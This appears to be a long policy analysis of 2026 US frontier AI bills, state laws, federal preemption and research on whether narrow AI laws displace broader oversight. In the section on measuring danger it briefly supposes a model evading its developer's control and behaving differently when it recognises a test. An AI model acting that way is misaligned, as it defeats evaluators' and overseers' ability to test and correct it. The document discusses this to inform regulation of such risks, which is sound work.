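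The SAFE AI Act would have the government set binding safety standards for models, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Trahan's revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, and under it a developer would mostly be free to release a model unless the government stopped it.

The proposals also differ over who does the testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before public release and before internal use. An evaluator on site could ask why a test gave a strange result and have it repeated the same day, which is hard to do from a written report.

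The SAFE AI draft goes further on liability than the July FRONTIER text, which relied on civil penalties and left general law in place. SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network while carrying out a harmless instruction, the hospital could sue the developer without identifying anyone who meant to break in. This rule applies Stone's mechanical story to liability and covers accidents that the national security route leaves out. Courts would still have to decide what counts as unintended when a careless customer has given the agent far too much access.

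The SAFE draft would also let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources used to build them, and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which models design their successors without people. No other law or bill described so far contains anything like it.

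### State law and starting dates

The treatment of state law changed quickly. In June, the draft Great American AI Act could have overridden all three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that its preemption of state law made it worse than having no federal framework.

The July bill narrowed this. It barred states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* presents the change as an answer to the earlier criticism. But Trahan's office, which described the ban as one on "new substantive obligations", also named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. Developers and states would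 probably have gone to court over whether those laws survived.

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, stressed that her state could set its own safeguards.

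The concession may have lost votes. Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of Trahan's revised bill, although she says they are still talking. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three proposals.

The SAFE AI Act also has the most obvious timing problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law in March 2027, evaluators would arrive in September 2028. The July FRONTIER text was faster on paper, giving its regulator 180 days to write the main rules.

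None of the three will pass in its present form before the current Congress ends in January. Unfinished bills lapse then, so sponsors will have to introduce them again. This is only a small setback for the SAFE AI Act, because its sponsors published it on 2 December as a discussion draft (Targeted News Service).

### Why all three chose Commerce

The most likely reason is precedent. The Commerce Department already houses the government's testing centre, and successive proposals have built on it. The June draft would have given the centre a firm basis in law, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A House Science Committee text (2026) from the same month put a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST, also part of Commerce. The department also has experience of stopping sales through export licensing.

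The choice also suits the congressional committees. The July FRONTIER bill would send yearly reports on the verification market to House Energy and Commerce and to Senate Commerce. Maria Cantwell, the Senate committee's likely next chair, included catastrophic risks in her October principles (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). A bill that gave the work to the Energy Department would give a rival committee a reason to claim jurisdiction.

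A bill can assign AI regulation to a department without providing the staff to do it. Critics of the July FRONTIER bill pointed out that it created its regulator, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in a single line of the definitions. This officer would write the rules for safety frameworks, license the verifiers and receive the incident reports. Yet the bill authorised no money for the office, gave it no special power to hire experts and let it charge only limited fees. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years and allowed the testing centre to pay technical specialists above the normal government scale. The July bill did not mention the testing centre.

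The Commerce Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary without the presidential nomination and Senate approval that the department's other under secretaries need. With 180 days to write three sets of rules, a new appointee without a staff would probably have relied on industry drafts. A sponsor can correct these drafting faults in a page, but the correction takes money that another committee controls.

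### The five questions

| Question | EU chapter on general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (July) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law bind developers? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it apply before release and to internal use? | Partly before release, but not to purely internal use | Companies must report on both | Reports and emergency orders cover both | Approval before release | Tests before both |
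| Can officials examine the model? | Yes | No | No, private verifiers assess the largest companies | Through independent verifiers | Yes, inside the company |
| Must incidents be reported? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No such duty reported so far | Yes |
| Can officials order a fix or a stop? | Yes, including withdrawal | No, only seek penalties | Yes, for up to 90 days at a time | Yes | Yes |

New York's approach is similar to California's. Illinois adds an outside auditor. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act keeps the independent verifiers and the power to block a model.

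The EU's law is the only one in force that gives regulators both the right to examine models and the power to withdraw them. It began as a product-safety law and was not originally designed for frontier models.

### Can anyone measure the danger?

Licensing frontier models works only if the tests behind the licences are reliable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an assessment of a federal blueprint for frontier rules, warns that some of the necessary evaluation methods do not yet exist. It adds that a requirement to pass a federal test binds only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". If testers can examine three models a month and companies submit six, officials must either delay safe models or approve some they have barely examined.

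The problem is worse for loss of control than for cyberattacks. Testers can count how often a model succeeds in attacking a practice network, but they have no comparable way to show that it will never evade its developer's control, partly because it may behave differently when it recognises a test. This is a good reason not to treat a licence as proof of safety, but a weaker argument against incident reports or emergency orders, which don't require anyone to predict how a model will behave years later.

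Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues instead that the government should rely on a competitive market of verifiers, because AI is "hard to measure" and changes faster than any law. His argument appears in supporters' statements collected by Capitol Releases. Competition might well improve the verifiers' methods, but developers would choose who verifies them, and a verifier that found too many problems could lose customers. The July FRONTIER bill included licensing and an annual federal report on the verifiers' independence to limit this risk.

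The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. That seems right for now, provided the government can hire enough testers.

### Costs and capture

The direct costs look modest for companies of this size, though proportionally higher for the smaller ones. Suppose an annual audit costs $10 million. That would be about 3 percent of the yearly development budget for a developer that has spent $1 billion over three years, the minimum for the July bill's second tier, and 0.3 percent for one that has spent $10 billion. Delay could cost much more than the audit, since a few months' wait may make a new model uncompetitive.

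Fixed costs like these are one reason to fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Large developers can afford to comply with the rules, and they have the experts to help write them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, gives an example from October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. He judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. He worried more that the bill could prevent stronger rules later.

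The leak shows what one company wanted from Congress, but by Hashim's own account the three proposals that followed were all stronger. Companies could still capture the people who carry out the law later. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may start to see its problems as the company does, and some will hope for a job there.

### Does size mark danger?

All these laws use size to decide whom to cover, but size is an imperfect guide to danger. Training computation is easy to count, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it, and they can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations will therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models each year. The July FRONTIER bill let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them.

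Revenue is a worse guide. A company with $3 billion from investors and no product could train a model above the threshold and use it only for its own research. The July bill would put that company in the lowest tier because its revenue is below $50 million. It would have to report critical incidents, and the Secretary could order it to stop, but it would need no safety framework, audit or verifier. California's revenue threshold would also exempt it from the framework requirement. Revenue thresholds protect small businesses from paperwork, which is reasonable, but a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI is not a small business in any useful sense.

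The EU treats the computing threshold as a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ operations if its abilities are comparable, and a developer above the threshold can contest its model's classification. This gives officials more discretion than American companies would like, and it requires someone in government who can tell what an unfamiliar model can do.

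## Checking the legislative record for displacement

By early December 2026, Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law on sexual deepfakes, and had included rules on who pays for data centres' power lines in the energy-permitting law that President Trump signed on 3 December. It had passed no law to oversee the companies that build frontier models. Without a comparison, this gap is weak evidence that the narrower laws helped to displace broader oversight, as proponents of displacement would argue, because most bills in Congress fail, including many with no rival.

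### What the claim requires

Displacement means that a frontier law would have been more likely to pass by a given date if the same legislators had not taken up a narrower law and the rest of politics had stayed the same. Nobody can observe that alternative, but the size of the effect is limited by how likely the frontier law was to pass without the narrower one. If a frontier bill would otherwise have had a 10 percent chance of passing in a given year, a children's bill could lower that chance by at most ten percentage points, however many hours of committee time it used.

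Displacement happens most simply when a committee gives its time to one bill and never gets back to the other, whether or not the first bill passes. Legislators might also use a narrow law as cover, telling voters that they have dealt with AI. Some House Republicans came close to this in September when they answered questions about frontier safety by pointing to the Ratepayer Protection Act, the electricity bill that later failed in the Senate. Or a narrow law might contain a clause that overrides state laws on frontier AI. Each of these would leave some trace in a committee's calendar, politicians' statements or the text of a bill.

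Hashim's worry that Anthropic's draft bill could prevent stronger rules later is related, but it concerns a weak frontier law, not laws on children or elections. Representative Lori Trahan takes something like the stepping-stone view of her own frontier bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes her as saying it should "just be the start". Legis1 described the Senate Commerce Committee's agenda that August as a deliberate strategy to put children's safety ahead of broader AI regulation. That order would amount to displacement only if the broader bill failed because it had to wait.

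### Counting bills and laws

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum report, tracks 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies developing or using AI. Of these bills, 2.9 percent address frontier and other foundation models, 3.8 percent address chatbots, and 10.9 percent address generative AI, mostly the labelling of content.

These percentages can't be shares of 210 bills, because the smallest category in the supplement that Gluck and colleagues published is 0.4 percent, and one bill out of 210 would be 0.5 percent. A total of about 239 fits the figures, probably because some bills appear under more than one category. On that basis, there were about seven entries for frontier models, nine for chatbots and 26 for generative AI. About 13 more come under "AI safety", a separate category that includes safety testing and whistleblower protection,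 so the 2.9 percent for frontier models understates interest in the subject.

The count also leaves out election bills, so it cannot be used to tell whether deepfake laws displaced anything. Elections account for 4.5 percent, or roughly 46, of the 1,033 bills in a broader list from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which the supplement summarises.

Twenty of the 210 bills passed, which Gluck and colleagues give as about 9 percent. Nine of the 20 were still waiting for a governor's decision when the count closed, and Gavin Newsom later vetoed at least two of them, AB 1064 and SB 7. Frontier bills did better, with two of about seven becoming law (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act). A veto of either would have halved that rate, but there is no sign here that legislatures were pushing frontier bills aside.

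The figures for 2026 look worse for frontier oversight. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14, six in Democratic-controlled states and eight in Republican-controlled states. Over the same months, only Illinois came close to enacting a frontier law. Connecticut adopted the California and New York model's protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers, but not its risk assessments or incident reports.

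Shares of bills and laws don't measure political capital, even when the ratio is fourteen to one. A legislator can introduce a bill with almost no effort, and copying a chatbot bill from a neighboring state uses very little political capital. SB 1047 was a single bill, and it occupied lobbyists, newspapers and members of Congress for months. The ratio also doesn't show how many of the 14 states would have passed a frontier law otherwise. Only a handful of them had a frontier bill to consider.

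The states that passed frontier bills are more informative. New York enacted rules for AI companions in its 2025 budget before the RAISE Act reached the governor. Illinois banned AI from acting as a therapist in 2025, and its legislature passed the frontier bill SB 315 the following May. California passed its first chatbot law and SB 53 in the same session. If passing a chatbot law left a legislature unwilling to regulate AI further, these three should not have passed frontier bills. This doesn't prove that one law led to the other, because a legislature that likes regulating technology will tend to pass both. Testing for a causal link would require comparing states that were equally keen on AI regulation, only some of which took up chatbots first.

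### California in 2024 and 2025

California comes closer to a controlled comparison because the governor and the sponsor were the same in consecutive years. In September 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after signing 17 other AI bills that month by his office's count, or 18 by the National Law Review's.

Competition for time cannot explain the veto, because the legislature had already passed both SB 1047 and the narrower bills, and a governor can sign as many bills as he likes. More plausibly, the narrower bills gave Newsom cover for the veto. His veto message praised the legislature's other AI proposals as thoughtful and listed the risks they addressed, including deepfakes, threats to privacy and disruption to jobs. A governor might write this to excuse a veto by pointing to narrow laws, or because he had decided on other grounds and did not want to look friendly to the industry.

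In the message, Newsom also gave a reason unrelated to the other bills. He objected that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since a smaller model might be just as dangerous.

In 2025 Newsom again had many narrower AI bills to consider, including bills on chatbots, digital replicas and automated management. He signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and SB 243, the chatbot law, two weeks later. The narrower bills would have given him the same political cover for vetoing SB 53 that he had in 2024, but he didn't use it.

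SB 53 was less demanding than SB 1047. Gluck and colleagues note that the 2025 frontier bills in California and New York dropped SB 1047's outside audits and its shutdown requirement. SB 53 also followed the advice of the experts Newsom had convened after the veto, who recommended greater transparency and protection for whistleblowers. One of their leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had criticised SB 1047 in print.

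The lobbying also differed between the two bills. OpenAI and Meta fought SB 1047, and several California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto it, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53. National politics had changed as well. By September 2025, Congress had tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI, and a Democratic governor could present a frontier law as filling a gap in federal regulation.

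These explanations overlap, and two years of one man's decisions aren't enough to tell them apart. But his decisions on bills that framed AI risk differently help a little.

| Bill | Main concern | Most demanding part | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophe | Outside audits and full shutdown | Veto |
| SB 942 (2024) | Deceptive content | Hidden marks in AI output | Signed |
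| SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophe | A public safety framework | Signed |
| SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | Disclosure and suicide protocols | Signed |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Children | No companion chatbots for minors without strict safeguards | Veto |
| SB 7 (2025) | Jobs | No dismissal by software alone | Veto |
| SB 1119 (2026) | Children | Assessments before release, and outside audits | Signed |

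In this table, the frame is a poor predictor of whether Newsom signed a bill. He vetoed strict bills about catastrophe, children and jobs, and signed milder ones about catastrophe and children. The children's bills followed the same course as the frontier bills: he rejected a strong version, promised to work on the subject, and signed another version the next year. SB 1119 fits this pattern less well because its audits are demanding, but OpenAI had endorsed it by then. Perhaps what mattered was whether at least one large developer could accept the bill. But that doesn't explain every case, since in 2024 Newsom also signed AB 2655, the removal rule for election deepfakes, which the platform X disliked enough to sue over.

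On this evidence, I would not say that the narrow laws of 2024 caused the veto of SB 1047, though they may have made it more comfortable to announce. Newsom had objected to the bill on its merits and faced heavy lobbying against it from his own party. I doubt he would have signed it if he had had fewer deepfake bills to sign.

### Exemptions from federal preemption

Preemption threatens frontier oversight more directly than competition for time does, because a single clause in a federal law could override existing state frontier laws. Since 2025, the people drafting such clauses have repeatedly offered to exempt laws about children.

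The first attempt was the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Shortly before the Senate vote, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, as Axios (2025) reported. It would have exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses, but states would have had to show that even these laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the deal after others objected to that condition. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole moratorium, according to Andrews.

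President Trump's order of December 2025 has similar exemptions. His advisers may not propose overriding state laws on child safety, or on computing infrastructure and data centres. This limits what they recommend to Congress, but does not prevent the Justice Department's task force from suing over a children's law. In its summary of the framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026, the law firm Proskauer highlights child safety and privacy, copyright, liability and preemption, but not catastrophic risk.

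| Proposal | What it would spare or add for narrower harms | What it would do to state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Spare laws on children and likenesses that met the burden test | Suspend them for five years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Spare child safety and data-centre laws | Expose them to lawsuits and to a future act of Congress |
| Blackburn's package, summer 2026 | Add federal rules on children, likenesses and age verification | Override some state AI laws, with the scope in dispute |
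| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Leave states free to protect children | Bar new state duties for three years, with federal duties in their place |

If state legislators fear preemption, the exemptions give them a reason to work on child safety and leave frontier models alone. Brennen sees some sign of this in the 2026 laws, which moved towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection, but he also says that child safety and data centres would have attracted plenty of attention without the order. If the threat to withhold federal broadband money deterred states, those with the most to lose should have held back. States without new AI laws did have more of this funding on average, $921 million compared with $742 million, but California alone accounts for that gap. California then enacted a law in September, and counting it among the states with new laws would reverse the difference.

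The exemptions may have steered some legislators, but there is little evidence that they did. Interviews with sponsors who dropped a frontier bill would help test this, as would a comparison of drafts from before and after the order.

The exemptions are also narrower than they look. A state law that requires a developer to train sexual role-play with children out of its underlying model protects children, but it also regulates how a company builds AI. Roll Call describes the FRONTIER Act as overriding state laws "related to AI development", so a company might argue that the act cancels this requirement even though it leaves states free to protect children. A law that only requires a chatbot to show a crisis line would be much safer from that challenge. The children's laws that most directly regulate the model are therefore the most likely to end up in court, and they would also be the most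 useful as stepping stones.

In June 2026 the White House and Blackburn were working on a deal to override some state AI laws. In return, the administration would support the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that children's groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws and that White House officials disagreed about how far to go. Blackburn had spent years on the Kids Online Safety Act, which passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 but did not pass the House. Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026) says she had recast it to fit the administration's position on preemption. A meeting with Trump on 20 July ended without his endorsement.

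Frontier advocates have most reason to fear the form of displacement in which supporters of a popular children's bill accept preemption of state laws to get it passed. People in other states would then lose protections against a different danger, even if attention to that danger had not declined.

So far, the movement for narrower laws has mostly helped to protect frontier laws. After preemption failed again in December 2025, as an addition to the defence bill, Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credited a coalition of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, allies of Steve Bannon and supporters of Bernie Sanders. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked enforcement of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and a senator's worries about children and performers helped to defeat it. Without the movement for narrower laws, there might be no state frontier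 laws to displace. But Blackburn's package offered a separate deal, and the coalition lasts only as long as its members refuse such deals.

### Why the Senate talks stalled

In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating the bill most likely to lead to federal action on frontier models that year. The draft included a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, and a company could have challenged a block in federal court.

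The talks looked promising but stalled in under three weeks. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce the bill within a week. The next day, Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. "We don’t yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

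The senators disagreed on several points, including who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch approach, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Anthropic also had objections, according to Newsquawk, which relayed a Punchbowl News report. The company wanted developers to be required to disclose risks publicly, and did not want the Commerce Department to have a continuing power to seek injunctions. By that account, the senators had been close to proposing a bill before this disagreement put it on hold.

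Any agreement would then have had to get past the Speaker and the president. Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could "self-regulate". Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Overriding a veto would have required a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

None of this involves a narrower bill, but a change in the Senate Commerce Committee's schedule over the summer looks like displacement. Cruz had planned a committee session on frontier AI before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation, according to The Next Web's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026). The committee met on 5 August instead to consider five children's bills, and the agenda in its *Chairman Cruz Announces Kids Safety Markup* (2026) includes no frontier bill. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed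 at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that the committee approved four of the five. One of them, the CHATBOT Act, was Cruz's own.

Cruz's explanation is the best direct evidence for displacement in the federal record, because a chairman with limited time chose one subject over the other and said so. But chairmen also like to give flattering reasons for postponing something that isn't ready. Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the Final Countdown*, a newsletter on technology policy, attributed the delay to unfinished negotiations over mandatory testing, government oversight and measures to reduce risk. Later events support that explanation. In mid-September, almost six weeks after the children's session, the negotiators still had not published a text for the committee to vote on, and two weeks after that they still disagreed.

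The children's bills may still have done some harm. A fixed date forces negotiators to settle, and Cruz removed the date. The committee's staff had to prepare five other bills, and after the vote Cruz wanted to get them through the Senate and negotiate with the House, which had its own version. On 21 July, Duball counted only 33 shared working days left in the year for the two chambers, so even a short delay mattered. An earlier deadline might have produced a compromise by August, although the same people had failed to find one by the end of September, even with employees and chief executives of AI companies publicly warning of catastrophe.

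I think the children's bills probably delayed the frontier bill by a few weeks, and that the frontier bill had little chance of becoming law in 2026 even without that delay. Someone who thinks the senators needed only one more deadline to reach a deal, and that Trump would have signed a bill with Thune's name on it, would have reason to think the delay mattered more.

The Ratepayer Protection Act is less likely to have caused the standstill, because it reached its procedural vote in the Senate only on 30 September, the day after the standstill became public. The data-centre rules that became law in December were in a separate bill. The September vote did show that the Senate could find time for an AI bill if the leadership wanted to. Roll Call quotes John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, citing the tight schedule and other priorities as reasons not to expect a vote on AI safety. The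 shortage of time was therefore partly the result of Republicans choosing to prioritise a bill that they could agree on and that required almost nothing of developers.

A narrow bill about frontier models could displace broader AI legislation more easily than a bill about children or electricity could. In September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass, without a vote, a bill requiring AI models to have a "kill switch" controlled by the companies (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). A House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also requires a kill switch, but would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Voters would hear the same phrase for both bills, so under Kennedy's version a senator could say that Congress had dealt with runaway AI, even though officials would still have no power to stop a model. Kennedy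 defended his bill by saying that a broader one "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the weeks after it. If he was right, his bill had nothing to displace in 2026, and its effect would depend on whether the next Congress treated the subject as closed.

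## What experiments and past policy sequences show about displacement

Experiments can test part of the displacement claim by offering a small policy to half the participants and checking whether it changes their view of a larger one. Most of these experiments concern climate change, where some researchers worry that cheap measures aimed at households reduce support for taxes and regulation. They call this effect crowding out, and it is the public-opinion equivalent of displacement.

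### A green nudge and a carbon tax

The closest parallel to the worry about narrow AI laws comes from six experiments that David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published in 2019. The smaller of the two policies in the experiments was a nudge, which steers people towards a choice without forcing it. Electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The larger policy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. Participants imagined they were policymakers. Half could only accept or reject the tax, and the rest could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither.

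The second group could adopt both policies. Yet in the first study, with 201 people, 55 percent of that group supported the tax, compared with 70 percent of those who could consider only the tax. In a repeat of the test with 800 people, the gap shrank to about eight percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

A later study showed more clearly when crowding out happens. The green nudge cut support for the tax from 45 to 26 percent, while a nudge that helped people save for retirement left it at 44 percent. The green nudge also reduced support among experts. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, 76 percent supported the carbon tax if they considered it first, compared with 59 percent if they had already considered the nudge. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

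In the last study, support for the tax fell from 70 to 60 percent when the nudge came first. It returned to 72 percent when the researchers explained that the nudge would have little effect on total emissions. The explanation barely changed support for the nudge itself, so at least in a survey, people can learn that a policy will have little effect and still support it.

Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, had found a similar effect in Japan, where the government had asked people to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017) describes his survey of about 12,000 people. The half who first ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken were about 13 percent less likely than the other half to support a higher carbon tax. When Werfel later gave the checklist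 to about 200 people who had not seen it before, those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most.

In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), a checklist with a single, very easy step had no effect on support for climate policy. Werfel's explanation is that people withdraw support when they think they have already made enough progress. If this applies to laws, a law that plainly does very little is less likely to reduce support for a stronger one than a law that looks like a serious answer.

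### Failures to find the effect

Other researchers have found mixed results. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Those who first read about the importance of individual action gave less support to climate policy for farming.

*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) found no loss of support for government action among 303 Iranians, 308 Australian students and more than 600 other Australian adults. Participants rated policies that mainly concerned either lifestyle changes or government action, then answered questions about government climate policy. In the second experiment, each group saw only one kind of policy, and all the policies concerned energy, which should have made any loss of support easier to detect. Support for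 government action still did not depend on which kind people had seen.

This study drew on a 2023 project by Hagmann, Liao and colleagues but did not repeat it exactly. *Costly Distractions*, their paper, argues that individual and systemic remedies compete for the limited attention of the public and policymakers. Participants in the 2023 project also had to propose policies of their own. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that this task may have led people to repeat the kind of remedy they had just read about because it was fresh in their minds, which might partly explain the earlier result.

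*Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) offers a more useful explanation of the mixed results. It found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy, and did so only when the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry. A carbon tax raises what individuals pay for petrol and heating, whereas rules for frontier developers would mostly burden a few very large companies, so voters have less reason to prefer a cheaper substitute. Legislators may have more reason, because a chatbot bill would let them avoid a fight with those companies.

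### Experiments on AI messages

Critics of talk about human extinction have long argued that it distracts people from present harms such as bias and deepfakes. This is the opposite of the worry about narrow laws, and the best-known experimental study on AI tests it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States with some in Britain. Participants read five news items about existential risks, present harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

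The items about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this result. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

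This is mild evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that more concern about one danger means less about another. It provides little evidence on whether passing a law on one danger reduces demand for a law on another, because reading that chatbots harm children is different from reading that Congress has solved the problem.

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran a field experiment with a think tank, sending emails about AI to more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information. Some framed AI as a matter of technological competition and others as a matter of ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one of the stories, which was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition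 error. A control group received only background on the think tank.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the resulting paper, reports that stories increased engagement by 34 percent over the control and expert information by 28 percent. The two frames did similarly well. These are relative increases, so if 10 percent of control offices had engaged, stories would have raised that to about 13 percent. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, which takes much less commitment than sponsoring a bill.

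Legislators in states with less experience of AI policy were more likely to engage. This could be because interest fades once a state has acted, as displacement would predict, or equally because experienced offices did not need an introductory webinar. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not randomise which states had already legislated. Researchers could test displacement more directly by telling a random half of legislators that a chatbot law had just passed, then asking all of them for a meeting about a frontier bill.

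### Framing and support for particular rules

Several newer studies examine public opinion on rules and regulators. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of imaginary proposals with randomly mixed features, to measure how much each feature matters by itself. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They also preferred government to company control, and international to national rules, but by only about a quarter of that margin.

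Respondents preferred government to companies as the regulator of AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace. Their preference for safety hardly changed across the three areas. Framing may therefore influence people's choice of regulator more than their demand for safety, although the study did not test children's safety, elections or frontier models.

Praise for AI can lower support for regulating it. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that describing AI as good for the environment had this effect in a study of 2,142 Americans.

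Advocates also have a practical reason to start with narrower harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper makes the stepping-stone argument that campaigns about everyday harms can create demand for structural rules on AI, but it did not test whether people mobilised by those harms go on to demand such rules. A parent who joins a campaign about chatbots may stop campaigning once a chatbot law passes.

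### Who people want in charge

American surveys find broad support for regulating AI but less agreement about who should do it. In February and March 2026, 65 percent of adults said there was too little regulation of AI and 52 percent wanted the federal government to lead, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a poll of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, while the export order on Anthropic's models was in force. In that poll, 49 percent wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes, and 15 percent wanted AI companies to have it. Asked whom they trusted more to judge a model's safety, 30 percent chose the government and 14 percent chose Anthropic, so most chose neither.

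Fathom's *AI Governance* found that more people trusted technology companies (61 percent) than federal agencies (51 percent) to govern AI, while 71 percent trusted independent experts. Fathom promotes independent verification of AI, which the result for experts supports. The polls also asked different questions. Someone can doubt an agency's competence and still think that an elected government should make the final decisions.

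Trust also depends on who holds power. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows that Democrats had become the more sceptical party by February 2026. A bill that names a particular agency may therefore lose some of the support for regulation in general.

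### Why popular rules don't get floor time

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which voters preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI to no regulation by 78 percent to 14. The institute campaigns for such rules. When it asked about oversight in other ways, support was as low as 59 percent, for national security testing of the most capable models. The questions differed in policy as well as framing, so the 19-point range does not measure the effect of framing alone. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported in May that 77 percent of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

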